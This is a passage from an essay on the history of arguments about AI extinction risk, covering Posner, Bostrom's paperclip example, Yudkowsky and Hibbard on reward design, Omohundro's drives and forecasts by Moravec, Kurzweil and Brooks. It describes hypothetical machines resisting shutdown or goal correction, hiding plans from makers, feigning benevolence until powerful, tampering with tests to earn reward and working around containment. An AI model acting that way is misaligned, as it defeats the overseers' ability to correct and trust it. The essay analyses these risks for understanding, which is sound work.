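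Posner concluded from the label that slowing technology down may be "the right response", since technology causes scientific accidents. This would be bad advice about asteroids, which only better technology can deflect. The label also shifts attention from villains to well-meaning researchers. The threat of punishment would do little to deter them, because they don't expect to hurt anybody.

The advice suits particle accelerators better than it suits robots. Some feared that colliding nuclei in an accelerator might produce a strangelet, a particle of an unfamiliar kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The laws of physics determine whether this can happen, so physicists can only choose whether to run the experiment. Few people or institutions are also involved in that choice. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) points out that the US Department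 of Energy owns the accelerator that most concerned Posner, at Brookhaven on Long Island, and that Posner admitted private parties would have little incentive to build one. A government could end that risk by no longer funding the accelerator.

Private companies have strong incentives to build clever robots. Governments have no single experiment to cancel because, as Friedman notes, intelligence is continuous and has "no obvious line to avoid crossing". Each decision is only whether to build a machine a little smarter than the last one. But a robot's behaviour depends on its design, so its makers can reduce the danger by designing it better as well as by limiting development.

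Posner therefore recommended slowing down and programming carefully. Slowing down helps if it gives programmers more time to get the goals right. But the two recommendations can conflict, because if only the careful programmers slow down, the careless ones will finish first.

The robots also fit the class awkwardly. Moravec's version, in which companies ruin us in the ordinary course of business, would fit better beside global warming. A revolt that no human wanted counts as an accident, even though the robots seem to intend it, because Posner's intentional class covers only catastrophes that malevolent humans bring about.

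This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it could mislead anyone who has to design the precautions. The concrete shell around a nuclear reactor works partly because the reactor, like most causes of accidents, doesn't try to get past it. Rebellious robots might study whatever people had built to contain them and work around it. Even if an accident created them, guarding against them would be more like guarding against terrorists, and the robots would be smarter than the people guarding against them.

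### How independently Posner reached his conclusion

MIRI lists fourteen earlier writers whom Posner seems not to have known, among them Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky. Much of his analysis nevertheless agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's basic points, which is partly why MIRI finds it interesting. MIRI isn't a neutral judge, since Yudkowsky works there and the agreement of an eminent outsider is welcome. But the observation is fair. If only people who read each other's papers and go to the same conferences believe something, they may have talked one another into it, and Posner didn't belong to that group.

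Posner, Joy (2000) and Friedman all relied on Kurzweil's forecasts. Their agreement about whether and when such machines would arrive therefore adds little to what Kurzweil had already said.

Posner probably did not test that forecast much. Parson complains that Posner hardly digested the material he took from other sources, and that long passages read like a summary by a team of research assistants. This complaint was mainly about the four risks that Posner studied closely, and he probably took less care with robots.

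Posner's judgement that the machines would be dangerous is worth more. Kurzweil foresaw a utopia, but Joy and Posner both took his forecast and found it worrying. This suggests that the worry follows fairly naturally from the forecast and isn't peculiar to a small circle of specialists. Still, Posner had other influences. Kurzweil's book contained Kaczynski's passage about people becoming dependent on machines, so an attentive reader would already have met one gloomy scenario there. Rosen reports that Posner got the idea for *Catastrophe* from Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel about the extinction of humanity, and one of the fates he imagined for us came from *The Matrix*.

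Posner had also read something by Friedman, which MIRI doesn't mention. His remark about "near-gods" was a reply to Friedman, who had described becoming one as the upside of rapid scientific advance. In a draft of April 2002, Friedman makes the comparison with chimpanzees and says that artificial intelligence "might beat nanotech in the annihilation stakes". Posner may have taken the comparison from him, though it is obvious enough for two people to think of it separately. If he did, he was still independent of the specialists, but he had drawn on someone else who worried about clever machines.

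As MIRI acknowledges, Posner also differed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky about why the machines would be dangerous. His fear of a robot revolt adds a reason to be wary of them, but it lends little support to the claim that a machine could destroy people while doing exactly what its programmers had told it to do.

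## Bostrom and Yudkowsky: a machine given the wrong goal

A machine could also wipe out humanity without rebelling. In a short passage of *Existential Risks* headed "Badly programmed superintelligence", Bostrom wrote that the builders of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that led it to annihilate humankind. He assumed that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so.

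His example of such a mistake is turning a subgoal into a "supergoal". A subgoal matters only because it helps to achieve something else, as catching the bus matters to someone who wants to get to work. A supergoal matters for its own sake. In the example, we tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Bostrom told this story in one sentence. Here it is with the missing steps filled in:

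1. An engineer wants the answer to a hard problem in order to design a safer bridge. Solving the problem is a subgoal, and the engineer would give it up if it started to endanger the people who were going to use the bridge.
2. The programmers make solving the problem the machine's supreme goal. They leave out the bridge and the people, perhaps because these seem too obvious to mention.
3. The machine compares its possible plans by how likely each is to produce the correct answer. More computing power makes a correct answer likelier, so the best plans begin with building more computers.
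4. Computers need matter and energy. The machine is a far better engineer than any human, so it finds ways to make computers out of almost anything, and it uses up the most convenient materials first.
5. It then moves on to the soil, the oceans and the air. People die because they need these things, or because the machine uses the matter in their bodies as well.

The deaths in the last step result from the programmers' mistake in the second. The machine kills people only as a side effect of pursuing its goal, much as a builder kills worms when digging foundations. It would act the same way on an uninhabited planet.

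The example works only if the problem is hard enough. A machine told to calculate the thousandth digit of pi would finish long before it dismantled anything. Even for an easy problem, the wording of the goal would matter, because a machine told to be as certain as possible could always build another computer to check its answer. The example also assumes that the machine can act on the world. A program confined to the hardware people had given it would do little harm unless it persuaded someone to release it, as Vinge and Bostrom imagined.

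### Paperclips

The paperclip example, now much more famous, comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced artificial intelligence. He first uses it to argue that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have the supergoal of serving humanity and no desire to revolt. It could also have an arbitrary goal, such as "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Later in the paper, Bostrom describes a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals and gives it the paperclip goal. The machine turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

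The paperclip example avoids a weakness of the calculator story, because the goal of making "as many as possible" has no end point. The trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, so the machine always has a use for more metal. People able to build a superintelligence seem unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but Bostrom also described a subtler one. The machine might create a world that we would now call desirable but that had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. People might survive that, but it would still be an existential disaster in his sense.

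The programmers might not be able to correct the goal afterwards. A machine whose top goal is X judges every option by how much it helps to achieve X. Changing its goal to Y would probably achieve less of X, so the machine has no reason to change. Bostrom illustrated this with friendship, writing that someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't your friend, because a true friend wants to go on caring about you. He meant the argument as good news, since a machine that starts out friendly won't deliberately stop being friendly. But it applies equally to the paperclip machine, which he expected to resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal.

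This reasoning assumes that the machine has one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom accepted that the reasoning need not apply to people, whose drives compete and vary with their state. A smoker, for example, can sensibly want to stop wanting cigarettes. A machine with similarly competing and changing drives might let people change its goals, but it might also drift away from good ones.

A superintelligent machine would probably realise what its makers had meant. Bostrom even suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind our requests. But it would act on that intention only if its goal was to do what we intended. The paperclip machine could correctly predict that its makers would be horrified and use that prediction to keep its plans hidden from them.

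### Minds unlike human ones

Yudkowsky (2006) tried to explain why people find such a machine hard to imagine. Humans predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share a basic design. Yudkowsky attributed this shared design to evolution. If a complex organ needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, so a gene that was useful only alongside the other nine would hardly ever help anyone. A complex organ can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species comes to have it.

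Yudkowsky argues that programmers are not limited to building minds like ours. He imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny dot, and writes that two artificial intelligences "might be less similar to one another than you are to a petunia".

Yudkowsky used old science-fiction magazine covers, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, to illustrate the mistake. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't ask whether a giant insect would. If challenged, the artist might reply that advanced aliens would discover how nice soft skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to do that. Like the aliens in that reply, Posner's self-aware robots reconsider their goals and arrive at something very like human pride.

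Yudkowsky also cited a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still pictured it as strongly humanlike, though less so than others who heard the same stories about God. The experiment is a reason to distrust forecasts that merely feel obvious, though it doesn't show how a real machine would behave.

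The same caution applies to pessimistic forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine might not have the goal of making them. He called the inference from ability to action the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, and one of his examples was the argument that a machine able to wipe out humanity would do so. An argument that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore needs, in addition to the variety of possible minds, a reason to think that machines with very different goals would harm people in the same way.

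### Why many goals could lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) offered such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a 2008 conference volume. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

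In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied this to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play any more games once it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and trying to prevent the shutdown would take as long as winning one game. Trying is worthwhile if it has a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of success. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, takes the example further. If the robot believes that its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in its goal counts against murder.

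A machine's goal can lead it to seek resources in the same way. A chess robot can use more computers and energy to play better, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. A machine that cures diseases or makes paperclips can also use more resources to do its job better.

Omohundro also thought that self-improving machines would become more consistent in pursuing their goals. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent can rule out losses of this kind only by behaving as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. A machine that could rewrite itself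 would have an incentive to remove any inconsistencies that wasted its resources.

But the theorem doesn't restrict which goals the machine may have. A perfectly consistent machine could give its highest utility to outcomes in which it switches off when told to. Resistance to shutdown comes from a goal that covers a long stretch of the future and gives no weight to obedience. A program whose only goal is to find the best next move gains little from still running next week. Designers could therefore avoid much of the danger by keeping goals short-term, but many of the tasks people want machines to do, such as running a factory or curing a disease, take a long time.

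Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, later separated two claims that the argument depends on. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the theory from several directions, including moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and behave well, but the discovery may not be enough to change what it does. Many people believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it.

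### Two kinds of failure

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts to build a friendly machine into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. His example is a team that programs a machine to establish communism because the team expects communism to make people happy. That is a factual belief, and a clever machine could discover that it was false. The machine would still establish communism, because the team had programmed it to do that rather than to make people happy.

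In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does. In Yudkowsky's example, which may be a legend, the US Army wanted to use a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

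Bostrom's calculator is a philosophical failure if the programmers thought that only the answer mattered, and a technical failure if they thought they had also programmed the machine to spare people.

### The exchange with Hibbard

Yudkowsky's main example of a technical failure was a proposal that Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published in 2001. Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to feel "unconditional love for all humans". Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the system also classified a tiny picture of a smiley face as happiness. A superintelligence could make far more of those pictures than real smiles, and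 might fill the galaxy with them.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and punishment, with one specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and many algorithms fit it. Hibbard also found the smiley-face story contradictory, because the machine in it is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

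Yudkowsky and Hibbard had already argued about this on public mailing lists that June, in messages headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general to this way of learning, and that even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He added, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his last message, that a superintelligence could of course tell a smiley from a smile, but that the question was whether it would put them in different categories.

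In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counted the possible rules for recognising smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. A rule must classify each image as a smile or not, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of the number of images. Any realistic set of training pictures is compatible with a vast number of these rules, including some that count smileys as smiles.

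Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and still agree about what is human. He argued that a machine would learn to agree with them too if it was rewarded for agreeing. In his second message, he abandoned hard-wired recognition in favour of this design, which he had proposed in 2004 and in which the machine keeps learning from people what happiness is.

Hibbard was right about reinforcement learning, and a story about one old network cannot show that every algorithm would fail. He was also right that machines would learn to tell smileys from faces, which ordinary software now does easily. Yudkowsky's numbers show that the training pictures don't determine which rule a machine learns. But learning methods favour some rules over others, so the numbers don't show that it will learn a bad one.

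But the charge of contradiction doesn't hold for the 2001 design that Yudkowsky was criticising. In that design, a simpler recogniser determines what counts as a smile, and the designers have already fixed its criteria. The superintelligence could therefore know that a smiley isn't a happy person and still pursue whatever the recogniser rewards.

Even a perfect recogniser would not have made the design safe. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Magical Categories*, a superintelligence could wire people's real faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) called the smiley-face argument "moot" and said his design had a different error from the one Yudkowsky had alleged. But the error he admitted was similar and also serious, since the machine would have modified humans to make them easier to satisfy and so collect its reward.

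If V(people, world) is how highly a group of people would rate a state of the world, a machine that maximises V(future people, future world) can raise its score by improving the world or by altering the people. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) suggested a machine that maximises V(present people, future world) instead. It predicts what people as they are now would think of the future, so drugging everyone would raise its score only if people today would approve.

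This removes the incentive to tamper with people's values, if the machine's model of present people is accurate. But it also gives present values great power over the future. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) noted that a machine with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. Hibbard discussed how a machine's values might evolve with humanity's. The machine could update its panel of judges from time to time, but then it might again have a reason to influence the people it was about to consult.

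By this time the two men agreed on much. In his book, Hibbard credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of those warning about machines like the chess-playing one that dismantles our bodies to build more circuits.

### How much time there would be to correct a mistake

A wrong goal is less dangerous if people have time to notice and change it. As long as programmers are smarter than a machine, they can rewrite its goals without its consent, but Yudkowsky thought this period might end abruptly. He compared Good's intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The team added the layers steadily, but the pile could not sustain a chain reaction until the 57th.

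If each improvement a machine makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces a total of about 1,670 before the process dies out. At an average of 1.0006, the process can keep growing. The machine might therefore seem to make ordinary progress for years and then surpass its makers after one more small change.

Hibbard's 2001 machine shows why the speed of improvement would matter. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. The goal causes trouble only once the machine can get smiles another way, and if it became superintelligent within a week, nobody would have time to correct it. Slower progress would help, because a clumsy attempt to fake smiles would alert its makers. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe machine might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, since it could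 not achieve its goal if people destroyed it first. If Thorstad's doubts about the intelligence explosion are correct, the danger would be less sudden, but the machine could still have the wrong goal.

### The difference from rebellion

In Bostrom's account, the machine's goal stays the same, and people die because the machine pursues it successfully. Posner's robot, by contrast, starts out taking orders, then acquires some other aim and stops obeying. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about machines that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes and leave none to support human life. They dismissed robots that develop "primate-like resentment" as science fiction.

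This is closer to Moravec's displacement, though Moravec needed many competing robots and Bostrom needed only one misprogrammed machine.

The two kinds of machine might look the same to someone trying to switch them off. The paperclip machine would disobey an order to stop, and might kill the person who gave it, because it was still carrying out its original instructions. To prevent this, its makers would have had to give it a different goal, or one that made it willing to accept correction. Treating it well would not have helped, because it was not acting out of resentment.

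Several objections to the rebellion scenario therefore don't apply to this one. A machine without feelings has no pride to make it revolt, but it could still make paperclips. Moravec's suggestion of building robots that enjoy their role would not prevent the harm, because the machine might enjoy making paperclips. Reflection would not lead a machine with a harmful goal to reform, just as it would not lead an obedient robot to rebel.

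Friedman's idea of "natural slaves", machines with no objectives of their own, is a better objection. A machine without the goal of answering a question would have no reason to dismantle the solar system to answer it. Bostrom's calculator is dangerous because it plans ahead and acts to ensure that it gets the answer. Bostrom's argument applies only to machines that pursue results in the world, but Friedman expected people to build such machines.

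Bostrom's and Posner's accounts both have to explain why testing wouldn't reveal the mistake and how the machine would become too powerful to stop. Posner's also requires the machine to develop a new motive, whereas a machine with a badly chosen goal only has to lack a reason to spare us, which could easily happen by accident.

### Goals that come from training

Bostrom wrote in 2002 as though programmers would choose a machine's goals and write them into it. Developers of today's leading systems instead train a model to predict human writing, then set it tasks, score the results and adjust its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In one widely used method, which resembles Hibbard's 2001 proposal, developers train one model to predict which answers people will approve of and use its scores to train another.

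Training can go wrong in two ways. The scores may reward the wrong thing, as in Bostrom's example, or they may reward the right thing while the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with high scores during training, as when the tank network learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. In the second case, as with the evolved programs Friedman imagined, nobody wrote the goal down, so nobody can find the mistake by reading it. Yudkowsky partly foresaw this in 2006, when he worried that researchers might build a working machine without understanding it and believe that it would be friendly.

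When training rewards high scores rather than actual help, a system can learn to game the grading. For example, a system that gets points whenever its program passes a set of tests can earn them by tampering with the tests. Hibbard's use of smiles as a stand-in for happiness has essentially the same problem.

A trained system could behave somewhat as Omohundro predicted without having its own survival as a goal. If it keeps trying to finish a job, it may treat anyone who tries to stop it as another obstacle. Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner for much the same reason.

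Yudkowsky's warning against reading human motives into machines also needs some qualification. He was considering all possible designs for minds, but today's models learn from large amounts of human writing, which is full of pride, resentment and principled disobedience. They may reproduce some of this behaviour without the feelings. If so, Posner's robots could acquire the motive he never explained from their training, without their makers intending it.

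## Could such machines be built within decades?

Displacement, rebellion and misprogrammed goals can kill people only if somebody first builds a machine clever enough to be dangerous. Posner thought this might be only decades away. Like Joy, he relied on Kurzweil, who had built on Moravec. Both forecasters used much the same method, which was to estimate how much computing a human brain does and extend the trend in the price of computing to find the year in which that much would become cheap.

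### Reading a date off a trend

Moravec started from the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it fairly well, and he had spent years writing programs that did a similar job for robots. He gave the arithmetic in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008):

1. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges or motion, about ten times a second each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
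2. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The circuitry that does this weighs 0.02 grams. The whole brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much, so it should need about 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million.
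4. A home computer in 2008 managed about 10,000 MIPS. It fell short by a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If computers double in power for the same price every 18 months, that takes 20 years, and if they double every two years it takes 27.

Moravec expected a robot with the intellectual abilities of a human being by 2040.

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, checked Moravec's figure against other parts of the brain. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed 100 billion calculations a second, and the brain regions that do this hold at least a thousandth of its neurons, which suggests roughly 100 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum suggested a total ten times higher. To be safe, Kurzweil used 10 quadrillion, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2025,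 or by about 2020 using specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer.

Joy reached a similar date by extrapolating the chip industry's past progress. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. Until 1999 he had thought the trend might last only until about 2010, when chips would reach physical limits. He changed his mind after hearing about progress in molecular electronics, which builds circuits from single molecules. Silicon chips kept improving well past 2010 without molecular electronics.

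Sceptics did not generally dispute the trend. One of them, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, used a slide in his lectures that showed computing per dollar doubling every 1.88 years.

Exponential growth also means that even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power would change the date little. Kurzweil calculated that if his estimate was a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years, and if it was a billion times too low, about 21 years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so he was assuming that computing power would soon double in less than a year.

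Ray Kurzweil's argument for accelerating progress in computing is in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that faster computers help people learn faster (dW/dt = bV). Then dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising.

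The weak point is the first equation, in which each addition to knowledge improves computers by the same amount, however much people already know. Kurzweil considered this conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects, but Thorstad's figures on semiconductor research suggest that each improvement takes more effort than the last. The equations describe what would keep the trend going, but they don't show that it must continue.

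Moravec's estimates of the brain were less stable than his dates. In the early 1970s, as he recalled in Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he thought a trillion operations a second would do, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide them within about ten years. By 1998 he had raised the figure a hundredfold. He also expected robots to climb a ladder of animal minds on the way to ours, and the rungs moved too:

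| Stage | Dates in Moravec's 1993 essay | MIPS needed, 1993 | MIPS needed, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Small mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level robot rose 33-fold, yet he still expected one by 2040. His explanation was that the price of computing had fallen faster than he had predicted. That is true of the 1990s, but a forecast deserves some suspicion when its inputs can change this much without changing the predicted date.

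### Where the programs would come from

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. But Moravec argued, in the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that artificial intelligence tends to improve as fast as its researchers get faster machines. The researchers' computers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for decades. When these began to improve around 1990, robots started to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances.

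The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on this in a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If progress depends on the computer that a typical researcher has, Hanson asked, could we speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest? He asked this to show that the claim was unclear. In the 2020s companies did something close to giving supercomputers to a few researchers, and progress sped up.

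Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods. He pointed out that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers quickly turned the data into working models. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, objects that he showed only that understanding of the brain was growing fast. He never measured the growth of software on the same scale as that of hardware, so the software could improve quickly and still arrive decades after the hardware.

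### Searle's objection

When Joy met Kurzweil in 1998, the philosopher John Searle was with them and argued that Kurzweil's future couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, he sits locked in a room with a book of rules in English. Somebody pushes a question in Chinese under the door, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to write a correct answer in Chinese. He concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand Chinese either.

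Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, replied to Searle's Chinese room argument that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese, so the whole room might understand it even if the man inside doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this, but it hardly matters for the risk of extinction because, as Posner saw, a machine can be destructive without being conscious. Searle's story assumes that the room gives correct answers, so its advice on how to win a war would be just as good whether or not anything in the room understood it.

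Searle's objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's hope that people would join the machines. If silicon can't be conscious, anyone who moved into a computer would die, leaving behind an intelligent program with their memories.

An argument against the danger would have to show that computers can't do something that people can. The physicist Roger Penrose tried to show this using Gödel's theorem, which implies that any computer working from a fixed, consistent set of axioms will be unable to prove some mathematical truths. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not computers, and looked for the difference in quantum effects inside cells. Brooks answered that the argument assumes mathematicians have no such limits, when there may be truths that they could never prove either.

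### What machines could do around 2004

By Brooks's account, computers of the early 2000s already beat people at some tasks that people find hard, including chess, symbolic algebra, circuit layout and complicated scheduling. But no vision program was much good at tasks that people find easy, such as telling an object from its background, reading a facial expression or recognising things in general.

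Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for this in his 1993 essay. Our ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people think of it as the difficult skill because they are not very good at it.

Robots therefore lagged furthest behind. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars across the Mojave desert, and none got further than about seven miles. Several cars finished a 132-mile course the next year. When Moravec wrote in 2008, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and most of them followed wires buried under factory floors. Customers sent back robots that worked faultlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into corners or fell down the stairs. The Roomba,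 a popular robot vacuum cleaner, moved about at random.

Joy, who had helped design three microprocessors, wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the ability to think was so clearly absent. Anyone who believed the forecasts in 2004 had to rely on the trend rather than on what existing machines could do.

### Brooks: possible in principle, but stalled

Brooks taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba. He thought artificial minds were possible in principle. A person, he wrote, is "a big bag of skin full of biomolecules" that interact according to rules, and since this kind of machine has emotions and consciousness, another kind could too. He thought that people who denied this mostly wanted to feel special. His doubts about the dates came from his work in robotics.

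Research on robots and artificial life (programs that imitate living things) had made exciting early progress and then stalled. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray put a single self-copying program into a simulated computer that made occasional copying errors. The memory soon filled with mutants, including parasites less than half the size of the original that relied on larger programs to copy them. Years of further work, some of it on thousands of computers, produced nothing much more interesting.

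Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks, breeding from those that moved best. Some became very tall and scored well by falling over, a small example of a badly specified goal. Others evolved to swim, crawl and fight over a green block. Brooks saw no significant improvement on that work for at least the next five years.

He considered four possible explanations:

- Researchers might have a few parameters wrong. Neural networks might work better with five layers of artificial neurons instead of the standard three, for example, or artificial evolution might need populations of 100,000 instead of 1,000. Brooks called these "perhaps" vain hopes, since somebody should have stumbled on the right combination by then.
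- The environments might be too simple, so that nothing forced the creatures to become more complex. But people who had tried to put everything together at once had produced unwieldy systems.
- Computers might be too slow. Brooks took this seriously because of Deep Blue. It chose its moves in essentially the same way as a chess program of the 1960s, but it examined 200 million positions a second, where the older program had managed a few hundred. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, said it played as though it had a plan. Still, computers had been getting faster for decades and researchers had always complained that they were too slow.
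- Something might be missing from our models of living things.

Brooks suspected that researchers were missing an idea, probably some new mathematics, which he called "the juice". He compared this to simulating falling objects without knowing about mass. The simulation would work well at first, because heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. But when the objects collided, no amount of adjustment or computing power would make them bounce correctly.

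The possibility that a key idea was missing was the best argument against predicting a date from a trend. If the problem was parameters, environments or slow computers, ordinary research would eventually fix it, and Kurzweil's extrapolation might be roughly right. If an idea was missing, progress had to wait for what Brooks called "a few Einsteins or Edisons", and nobody could predict the year of their discovery by extrapolation. Brooks's colleague Patrick Winston liked to tell students about a pet raccoon that was very good at opening things, though he had never imagined that raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon. People, too, might not be clever enough to make the discovery they needed.

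Brooks was right that the field was stuck, but his passing remark about layers proved more accurate than his bet on a missing principle. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recounts that around 2012, neural networks with about 12 layers, rather than the typical two or three, unexpectedly "crushed many other approaches" to computer vision, the field in which he had suspected a principle was missing. The extra layers also needed much faster computers and far more examples to learn from, so all three of the explanations he thought insufficient seem to have been partly right.

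New ideas also mattered. The large language models that followed rest on a network design published in 2017, but that design came from engineering and owed little to any new understanding of living things. Brooks points out that the artificial neurons in today's networks still essentially follow a model from 1960.

### Brooks on the fear of a takeover

Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, argued that powerful artificial intelligence is already evolving in symbiosis with people and won't arise from a sudden "big bang". If so, people would have used and adjusted to many slightly weaker machines before a superintelligence appeared, and would not face it unprepared.

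That would give people time to correct a machine with the wrong goal. But like Hillis's reply to Joy, it does little to ease concerns about displacement or dependence, since both would be gradual anyway. "Symbiosis" is also close to what Kaczynski feared.

Brooks later told the writer Martin Ford that he didn't fear superintelligence any time soon, for the simpler reason that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. Insects are a fair standard for robots but a poor one for superintelligence, which Bostrom defined by abilities such as scientific creativity and social skill. If Moravec was right about why reasoning is easier for machines than moving, a program could surpass every scientist before any robot could move as well as an insect.

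### The forecasts in late 2026

Moravec's forecast for robots failed. In 2008 he still thought that by 2010 there might be human-sized robots with lizard-like minds that could dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026) reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around the steps and clutter of almost any American home. He wrote that the homes in companies' videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. Brooks has his own robot company and may be hard on his rivals, but another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows how difficult the problem is.

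His own early forecast was no more accurate. Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002), a review of his book, reported that he expected practical household robots within 20 years. An owner would say "Get the newspaper" and the robot would go out, fetch it and shut the door.

By Moravec's figures a lizard's mind needs 20,000 MIPS, and ordinary computers passed that long ago, so slow computers can't explain the failure. Moravec wrote that if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once they had as much computing power as a whole brain, then brains must have some ability that computers lack, and scientists would have to find out what it was. Housework looks like such a skill, which gives some support to Brooks's suggestion that an idea is missing. But part of the problem is mechanical. In January 2026 Brooks listed batteries that last minutes, very slow grips, and humanoids that can't get up after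 a fall. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036.

Driverless cars have done better than humanoid robots. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, operated in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It still depends on remote staff. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent these staff so many requests to confirm what to do that cars blocked junctions across the city.

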